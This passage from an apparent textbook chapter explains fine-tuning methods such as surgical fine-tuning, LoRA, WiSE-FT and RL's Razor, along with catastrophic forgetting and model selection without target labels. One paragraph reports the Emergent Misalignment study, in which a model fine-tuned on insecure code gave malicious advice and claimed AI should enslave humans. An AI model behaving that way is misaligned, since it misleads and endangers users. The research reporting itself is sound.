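$$B' = BA^{-1}, \qquad v^\top\text{relu}(B'x_T) = v^\top\text{relu}(Bx_S).$$

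The second layer needs no change. Changing only $v$ may not work, because the old first layer may discard directions that now matter. If the images stay the same but the desired output is multiplied by $t$, setting $v' = tv$ is enough. Changing only the first layer may fail here. For instance, if every entry of $v$ is positive, the output can never be negative, so no choice of $B$ can reverse its sign.

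Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. The table gives target accuracy in percent. For the last column, they chose the block by its accuracy on held-out target data.

| Target data | What changes | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | Inputs | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | Inputs | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
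| Living-17 | Subtypes within classes | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | Subtypes within classes | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10, labels reversed | Outputs | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Link between background and label | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, and tuning a middle block worked best for new subtypes, such as vegetables absent from the source data. Tuning the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels changed. The clearest example is CIFAR-10 with reversed labels, where class 0 becomes class 9 and class 1 becomes class 8. Reordering the last layer's outputs solves this completely, and changing anything else only adds a risk of overfitting.

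A tinted lens on the hazard detector would be a reason to tune its first layers, and a decision to count puddles as hazards would be a reason to tune its last layer. Results on two natural shifts fit this pattern. Lee and colleagues adapted CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, to tissue slides from a new hospital, where staining and lighting differed. Tuning only the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers and 87.5% for tuning the last three. On satellite images from new regions, tuning the last three layers worked best, at 44.9% compared with 38.9% for tuning all layers.

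The advantage shrinks as labelled target data increase, because a large dataset limits overfitting by itself. It also varies with the layer being retrained. When Lee and colleagues damaged the first block of a trained network with random noise, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy and retraining everything gave 87.8%. When they damaged the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8% and retraining everything gave 91.3%.

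Choosing a block by trial requires one training run per block. A cheaper rule computes the ratio

$$\frac{\|\text{gradient}\|}{\|\text{weights}\|}$$

for each group of weights and gives higher learning rates to groups with higher ratios. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table, but fell short of the best single block on all except Living-17. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Prediction in Textile Manufacturing*, avoided the choice altogether. They took networks trained on one production line, fine-tuned different sets of layers for another line, and combined the resulting predictions. Their method was 5.66% more accurate than conventional networks, though this comparison does not separate the benefit of combining layer choices from that of transfer itself.

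Restricting which layers are updated matters even more when the new data has no labels. Lee and colleagues also tried adapting a network to corrupted ImageNet images by making its predictions on each new image more confident and consistent. When they updated all layers and carried the changes over from one image to the next, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8%. Updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%.

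### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right features. Suppose the detector has one feature for shape and one for the blue tint, each equal to 1 or −1, and its head computes $1 \times \text{shape} + 2 \times \text{tint}$. An untinted hazard scores $1 - 2 = -1$, and the detector classifies the road as clear. If the developers retrain the head on images where tint and hazards are unrelated, the weights might become 2 and 0. The hazard now scores 2, although neither feature has changed.

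Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks often behave like this. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 73.8% of images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network classified at least 93.7% of each kind of bird correctly. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94.0% with the same change.

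Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each combination of class and misleading cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested the method independently. Accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds rose from 72.9% to 92.6%. On skin lesions, where the misleading cue is a patch in the picture, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell considerably. The paper questions whether the new last layer has stopped using the unwanted features.

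Retraining the last layer seems to help because the retraining set is balanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training set. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks, but balancing can work here because the last layer is small and has not been trained on the held-out images. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they reused the training images.

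A new head cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new head could not tell cars from trucks with high accuracy, but it could when the correlation was 99%.

### Small trainable modules

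An adapter is a small module that changes a network's features while the original weights stay frozen. One common design uses a matrix $D$ to reduce a layer's output $h$ to $r$ numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, uses a matrix $U$ to expand the result to the original size, and adds it to $h$, giving $h + U\sigma(Dh)$. Training updates only $U$ and $D$.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, changes the weight matrices instead. In the notation of *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns becomes

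$$W = W_0 + \tilde{\alpha}BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\tilde{\alpha}$ is a scaling factor, typically a constant divided by $r$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$. For an input $x$, the matrix $A$ first reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ spreads these over the $m$ outputs. With $r = 8$, the update can therefore move a layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

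For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts

$$4{,}096 \times 8 + 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536,$$

or one 256th as many. The saving in memory is larger than the saving in weights alone, because the usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two further numbers for each weight that it adjusts. After training, the developers can add $\tilde{\alpha}BA$ to $W_0$ once and use the result as an ordinary matrix, so the finished network runs no slower than before.

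Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, and the network initially behaves exactly as it did before. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the two small matrices receive the gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \tilde{\alpha}\,GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \tilde{\alpha}\,B^\top G.$$

Only $B$ changes in the first step, because $B$ starts at zero and the other matrix's gradient, $B^\top G$, is therefore zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. Starting $B$ at zero also avoids the broken co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues observed, since each pretrained layer keeps the neighbouring layers it was trained with.

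### The same choices in language models

Suppose the city wants a language model to sort written reports from its road crews. Such a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and pretraining minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over a huge body of text. Continued pretraining minimises the same loss on new text, such as ten years of road reports. It needs no labels and can teach the model the crews' vocabulary.

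Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good answers, for example a report followed by the correct category and a short reason. The loss usually counts only the answer tokens. This is ordinary fine-tuning on labelled data, except that the model needs no new head because it answers in text. For both kinds of training, developers can update all the weights or only a low-rank addition to them.

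Prompting, like freezing a network, changes none of its weights. The developers put an instruction, and perhaps a few already sorted reports, in front of the new one. These examples still influence how the layers process the new report, because the model processes all the text together. Prompt tuning replaces the written instruction with trainable vectors. Lee and colleagues describe it as an extreme case of freezing, in which training changes only the network's input. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers would give 81,920 trainable numbers for the whole model, about as many as LoRA at rank 8 uses for a single matrix.

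### When low-rank updates match full fine-tuning

Early results suggested that LoRA's low-rank restriction barely reduced performance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA matched or slightly exceeded full fine-tuning of GPT-3 on two language tasks, with only 37.7 million trainable parameters for a model of 175 billion. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an average deficit of about 2 points across more than 100 tasks on a smaller model. It also cites a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, in which ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning in instruction tuning but not in continued pretraining. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 256 means about 2.1 million trainable parameters, an eighth of the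 number in the full matrix.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives the usual justification for LoRA, that fine-tuning changes weights in only a few important directions. Biderman and colleagues found that this is not literally true of full fine-tuning, where capturing 90% of the variation in the weight updates took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. LoRA may still do well if there is a good low-rank solution that nothing in full fine-tuning favors.

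More recent evidence suggests that much of the gap comes from settings and the amount of training data. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide for users of its training software, reports a 2025 result by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab that a correctly configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. That figure makes sense because training a matrix takes three operations that need similar amounts of computation: computing its output, passing gradients back through it, and computing the gradient of its own weights. LoRA skips most of the third operation.

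A reader's notes on the original post, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, list the conditions for LoRA to match full fine-tuning. The dataset should be small or medium-sized, and the adapters should cover the feedforward layers as well as the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever its rank. Some older comparisons may therefore have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since many used adapters only on attention layers and LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. Comparisons may also err in the other direction. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* mentions a 2022 finding that earlier reports of equal performance had often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to measure its accuracy.

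Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, found that a rank can be too low for the amount of training data. When it trained models to write up medical consultations, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, each with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ranks of 8 and above kept up. The experiment covered one task and no larger datasets, so rank 8 is not a general recommendation.

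LoRA probably has more trouble matching full fine-tuning in continued pretraining than in instruction tuning because the training data contain more information. Continued pretraining often uses a large amount of new text, with something to learn at every token, while instruction datasets are usually far smaller and mostly teach the model how to use what it already knows. In partial support, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites a proof that LoRA with sufficient rank can reach solutions comparable to full fine-tuning, provided that the weights move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Long training on unfamiliar text is likely to break that condition.

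Reinforcement learning is at the other extreme. The model receives a score for its attempt at a task, so a long answer may provide only one number to learn from. According to the notes on Schulman's post, this is one of the cases where LoRA does well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the weight changes in such training and found that LoRA's total change was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's. LoRA also left the model's input and output layers unchanged because they had no adapters.

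A small update can still change a model's behaviour a lot. In *You CAN Teach an Old Model New Tricks*, Han, Moon and Lee (2026) adapted a model with 2 billion weights that matches images to text. LoRA at rank 16 trained 6.4 million numbers, or 0.30% of the model's size. On a collection of broadcast and cultural images, the share of searches with a correct first result rose from 32% to 45%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 64% to 52%. Han and colleagues' method keeps the frozen model's output and appends a second one from a LoRA-adapted copy, so that users can choose how much each output counts. The original behaviour remains available, but the method requires running the model twice and storing vectors twice as long.

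## When does fine-tuning damage what the network already knew?

The image-text model that Han and colleagues adapted with LoRA got worse at ImageNet, a task far from its new domain. Fine-tuning can also hurt performance on the same task when the inputs change. A hazard detector fine-tuned on day images may improve on new day images (in-distribution) but do worse on night images (out-of-distribution) than it would have with its pretrained layers frozen.

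### How a random head distorts good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how fine-tuning causes this damage. A tiny network that detects road hazards can show the mechanism. Let $a$ measure how clearly an obstacle stands out in daylight and $b$ how clearly it stands out in headlights, so that $b = 0$ by day and $a = 0$ by night. The network computes one feature, $pa + qb$, and multiplies it by a head $v$ to get a score. Pretraining on all kinds of road images has set $p = q = 1$, so a hazard with $a = 1$ by day and one with $b = 1$ by night produce the same feature value. The correct score is 9 for a hazard and 0 for clear road, and the detector flags anything above 4.5.

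The developers have labels only for day images. On a day hazard the squared error is $(9 - vp)^2$, with gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -2(9-vp)\,p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = -2(9-vp)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = 0.$$

Linear probing, which trains only the head, raises $v$ to 9. Hazards then score 9 by day and by night.

Full fine-tuning starts from a random head, say $v = 1$. The score is 8 too low, so $v$ and $p$ both receive a gradient of size 16, although nothing was wrong with $p$. Because they also start equal, with small steps they rise together until both are 3. Day hazards now score $3 \times 3 = 9$. But $q$ is still 1, because no day image contains any $b$, so a night hazard scores $3 \times 1 = 3$ and the detector misses it. Stopping early doesn't help, because with $q = 1$, $v$ would have to reach 9 to score night hazards correctly, and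 it never exceeds 3.

Suppose the developers instead train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. Fine-tuning starts with the head at 9, where the error is already zero, so it changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks that predict a number, where the training inputs do not span every direction in which the shifted inputs vary. At every moment of fine-tuning,

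$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one, $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features, $k$ is the number of features and $w_\star$ is the true relation between inputs and output. The angle term $\cos\theta$ is positive if the pretrained features respond enough to directions missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the shifted data vary in their least variable direction. With perfect features, probing has no out-of-distribution error, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some. With imperfect features, fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error because it can adjust the features to fit the training data and probing can't.

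### Probing, fine-tuning, and both in turn

Kumar and colleagues used six training datasets and ten shifted test sets, and chose all settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the two averages first and then four of the shifts.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
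| Shifted, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, both built to resemble the original data closely. This fits the theory, which concerns large shifts. Fine-tuning also did better under shift when the pretrained features were poorer.

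The average gap of 7 points comes mostly from three test sets, where fine-tuning trailed by 18 to 24 points. On one of them, the transfer from sketches, fine-tuning was also 5 points worse in distribution. The theory doesn't predict that, and the cause may be the small training set of about 20,000 images. The result for probing followed by fine-tuning is more dependable. This method was best or about level with the best on every shift, and it took roughly the same computation as fine-tuning alone.

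To test whether distortion was the cause, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features on Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose shifted part contains new subtypes. In-distribution features moved by 0.0188 on average and shifted ones by 0.0167. The difference is in the expected direction but is only about 11%, whereas in the toy network the night feature did not move at all. The other two checks are more convincing. Probing before fine-tuning cut the movement to about 0.001 for both groups. And when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted test data, which real users could not do, fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing.

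### Averaging with the original weights

Some pretrained models can do the task before any fine-tuning. CLIP, for example, classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", which is called zero-shot classification. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed to fine-tune such a model in the ordinary way and then average every weight with its original value:

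$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

They call this WiSE-FT, and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift.

An example using only the head shows why averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can beat fine-tuning alone. Suppose a detector scores images with a weighted sum of two features, shape and a misleading blue tint, each equal to 1 or −1, and a positive score means a hazard. The original head has weights 2 for shape and 0 for tint. Fine-tuning on images where tint predicts hazards changes them to 2 and 3, so an untinted hazard scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and is classified as clear road. The averaged head has weights 2 and 1.5, so the same hazard scores $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and is classified correctly.

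Averaging only the head is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, but this isn't true of averaging all the layers of a deep network. For two unrelated networks, averaging all the layers usually produces something no better than random weights. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the original network and apparently stays in a region where the weights between the two models also give good accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but left the explanation open.

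WiSE-FT raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife cameras, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and lowered accuracy on the distribution used for fine-tuning by at most 0.3 points.

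Their baseline figures also show that feature distortion can't explain all the damage. Linear probing, which trains only a new linear head on CLIP's frozen features, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered the average over the five shifts from 73.3% to 71.8%. The features had not changed, so the new head must have caused the loss. Probing does less damage than fine-tuning in Kumar and colleagues' tests, but it can still do harm when the original model already had a good head.

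### Penalising movement away from the start

Another way to stay near the original model is to add a penalty during training:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{original}}\|^2.$$

In the simplest case, penalising the squared distance from the starting weights gives the same result as averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1 and the new data alone would move it to 3, with loss $(\theta - 3)^2$. Adding the penalty $\lambda(\theta - 1)^2$ with $\lambda = 1$ gives $\theta = 2$, the halfway point. Real losses rise steeply in some directions and barely in others, so a penalty and an average generally lead to different weights. Wortsman and colleagues report that averaging did better than regularisation in their tests.

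The plain penalty treats every weight alike. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, multiplies each squared change by $F_k$, an estimate of how strongly the old predictions depend on weight $k$. If two weights each move by 0.1, and their values of $F_k$ are 100 and 1, the penalties are 1 and 0.01, so training mostly changes the weight that matters less to the old task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a related penalty to LoRA's updates, which reduces the drop on the old domain by roughly 4 points compared with plain LoRA. The method estimates which weights matter using substitutes for the original training data, and a broader set of substitutes reduced forgetting further.

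### What language models forget

When a network loses old abilities while training on something new, the loss is called catastrophic forgetting, though it is often partial. Researchers who fine-tune language models usually test for it by measuring those abilities before and after fine-tuning.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured forgetting by the average score on three sets of questions about common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, Llama-2-7B scored 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256. After instruction tuning on code, it scored 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. Training on mathematics caused less forgetting, and the two methods scored almost the same. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning on mathematics, the model scored 55.9% with full fine-tuning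 and 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256. Much of the mathematical text was ordinary English, so fitting it required less change to the model.

Fine-tuning methods should be compared at equal performance on the new task, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. For instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming problems and caused less forgetting. In continued pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on school-level word problems, against 20.3% for the best LoRA model, and caused no more forgetting. Biderman and colleagues cautiously conclude that LoRA offers the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. They also tested weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, and both led to about as much forgetting as ordinary full fine-tuning.

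*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at large learning rates. This exception matters because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on written answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that the difference depends on how far the model's outputs move from those of the base model.

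Suppose the city's language model has to sort a report, and both "debris" and "obstruction" count as correct. The base model answers "debris" 40% of the time, "obstruction" 10% and something wrong 50%. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the model itself and reinforces the correct ones. If it keeps the two right answers in their original proportions, the model ends at 80% "debris" and 20% "obstruction". Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model is

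$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \ln 2 = 0.69,$$

the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on labels that always read "obstruction" leads to 100% "obstruction" and a divergence of $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Both models are perfect at the new task, but the supervised one has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct solution. The name refers to this preference.

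One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot controller on picking up a can. It tested dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping existing ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change in scores on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning gained the same skill but lowered those scores substantially.

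In a small image experiment, the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. The opposite direction, which the theorem concerns, explained 93%. Changes in weights explained between 34% and 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained about half. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, which is a strong correlation for such a simple measure but leaves room for other causes.

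The best evidence that forgetting depends on the outputs used for training, rather than the algorithm, comes from changing the labels. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labelling closest to the base model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers written by the reinforcement-learned model gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, so penalising wrong answers does not explain the reduced forgetting.

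### How the explanation has fared in 2026

Later work mostly supports the finding that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) trained a small mathematical model and again found the largest KL divergence and the most severe forgetting after supervised fine-tuning, with little of either after reinforcement learning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that supervised training keeps old behaviour only in proportion to the old examples in its data. If they make up 10% of the mixture, the best solution gives 10% of its probability to the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning keeps old behaviour without such examples, but the theorem assumes a training goal that explicitly includes that behaviour, so the result partly follows from the assumption.

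Forgetting may depend on where the training examples come from as well as how far the model moves. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted by almost exactly the same amount. The model trained on fixed examples retained 83% of its old performance, while the one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs retained 95%. This does not directly refute the claim that distance alone determines forgetting, because the set-up was small and the paper measures drift by MMD.

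Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on the old tasks, while the claim in *RL's Razor* concerns divergence on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, not the base model. They found that about 68% of the attention heads that mattered in the base model still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. This comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model.

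The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting comes from training on several tasks in a row. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence, from medical images to financial charts. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, accuracy averaged 70.1% when measured on each task just after training on it, and 55.9% across all five at the end. Supervised fine-tuning fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore forgot less, but it still lost 14.2 points, compared with 22.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

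Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks, where the forgetting happens. For answers of up to $H$ tokens and rewards that span a range $B$, they prove

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. With $B = 1$, answers of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 per token, the old score can fall by at most 10 points. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar. It may still work as a predictor, and it has the advantage that anyone can measure it without the old data. (Luo and colleagues link the *RL's Razor* result to a KL penalty in the training objective, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.)

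One remedy records which weights moved most during each task and penalises further movement of those weights in later tasks. This raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%, whereas protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. There is no record during the first task, so nothing protects the abilities from pretraining then. Even so, the model's average score on eleven outside benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 64.3%, although its score on one test of everyday photographs fell from 68% to 49%.

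Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do worse than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on answers written by a larger Qwen model. The Qwen student forgot much less than the Gemma student, and it scored higher on a hard science benchmark outside its training than the models trained with reinforcement learning. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, since a related teacher's answers are probably closer to what the student would have written.

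### Changes in behaviour outside the task

Benchmarks of old skills can miss some side effects of fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example giving malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. When the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, the same kind of code did not have this effect. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and what the model learned seems to depend on the apparent intent behind the code. This differs from forgetting because the model had not simply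 lost a skill, so a developer who tested only its coding and general knowledge could easily have missed the change.

### Keeping the old output and adding a new one

Every method so far changes the original model's outputs at least a little. This is a practical problem for a search system, which compares each query's vector with a stored vector for every document. If the stored vectors vary in every direction, any change to the query vector alters some of the similarity scores.

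Han and colleagues' method, called complementary subspace expansion, avoids this by storing a new vector beside the old one. It scores a match by

$$s = \alpha\,r_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{new}},$$

where $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the similarities under the frozen model and the adapted copy. Suppose two documents have old similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 and new ones of 0.4 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they score 0.55 and 0.70, so the second document comes first. Setting $\alpha = 1$ restores the old scores exactly.

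The table shows results at $\alpha = 0.5$. The search columns give the percentage of searches whose first result was correct. The frozen model's ImageNet accuracy was 64.4%.

| New domain | Search, frozen | Search, LoRA | Search, expansion | ImageNet, LoRA | ImageNet, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast and cultural images | 32.0 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 63.5 |
| Medical images | 14.2 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 49.1 | 63.8 |
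| Paintings | 20.4 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Satellite images | 8.8 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

Expansion kept most of LoRA's gain on three domains and all of it on satellite images, where LoRA cut the model's ImageNet accuracy by more than half. On medical images, expansion's gain was 10 points smaller than LoRA's. Its average scores on ImageNet and two general search benchmarks stayed within 4.8 points of the frozen model's.

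Giving the new vector more weight improves accuracy on the new domain but weakens the old abilities. On the broadcast and cultural images, the weight that did best in validation raised search accuracy to 46.5%, but ImageNet accuracy dropped to 53.1%, nearly as low as with LoRA. A simpler arrangement, keeping a frozen and a LoRA-adapted model side by side and sending each query to the right one, did better than expansion on all three mixed collections tested, but the system must know which domain each query belongs to. Expansion also needs a new vector for every stored document before it is safe to use. When only a quarter of the new vectors were ready, accuracy on the broadcast and cultural images fell from 34% to 27%.

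### Which remedies need target data

A city that has labelled day images but no night images can still use several of these methods. The original model and the fine-tuning data are enough for probing before fine-tuning, averaging weights equally, penalising all movement from the starting weights and training with LoRA. Reinforcement learning needs no old data either, but needs a way to score answers. Complementary expansion needs matched images and text from the new domain, and further pairs for validation if the developers want to tune $\alpha$.

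Importance-weighted penalties and mixing old examples into the training data both usually require examples of what the model should retain, or stand-ins for them. Luo and colleagues' method uses a record of earlier weight changes instead. By contrast, the surgical fine-tuning described in the previous section needs labelled target examples because it trains on them.

Choosing the fine-tuning settings is harder than applying the method. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in these settings greatly changed accuracy under shift, and that accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution was not enough to identify the best ones. More aggressive fine-tuning, for instance with a higher learning rate, could be more accurate on day images but considerably less accurate on night images.

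## How is a method chosen and tuned when the target has no labels?

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ of an alignment loss, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Developers normally train several versions of a network and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled examples. The city's footage has no labels, and the version that is most accurate on held-out source images may not be the most accurate on that footage. Suppose version A of the hazard detector gets 2% of day images and 20% of night images wrong, while version B gets 4% and 10% wrong. Day images make up 90% of the source data, so A's error there is 3.8% and B's is 4.6%. Night images make up 70% of the city's footage, so A's error there is 14.6% and B's is 8.2%.

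### How researchers tuned the published results

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) report in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that researchers in most papers use target labels to choose which version of a network to evaluate, basing the choice on true target accuracy. This practice is called oracle selection, and someone without target labels can't count on reaching the accuracy it gives.

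Some papers may also use target labels for tuning without saying so. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that some papers use the same settings for every transfer in a dataset without explaining where the settings came from, and suspect that these were tuned with target labels on one transfer. The organisers of the VisDA challenge released a separate labelled domain for tuning, which is fair, but a city with one set of cameras is unlikely to have such a domain.

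In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) looked up how the original papers had tuned 17 methods. They found no stated procedure for five, and four had no settings to tune. The paper on transfer component analysis (TCA) had used labelled target data. Target labels are still used for tuning. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) tunes its own method without them on two datasets, but all the published results it compares against on those datasets come from oracle selection, which uses target labels.

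### Validators that use source labels

A validator is a score used in place of target accuracy and computed without target labels. Two target datasets with identical images and opposite labels would get the same score, so every validator relies on some assumption about the shift.

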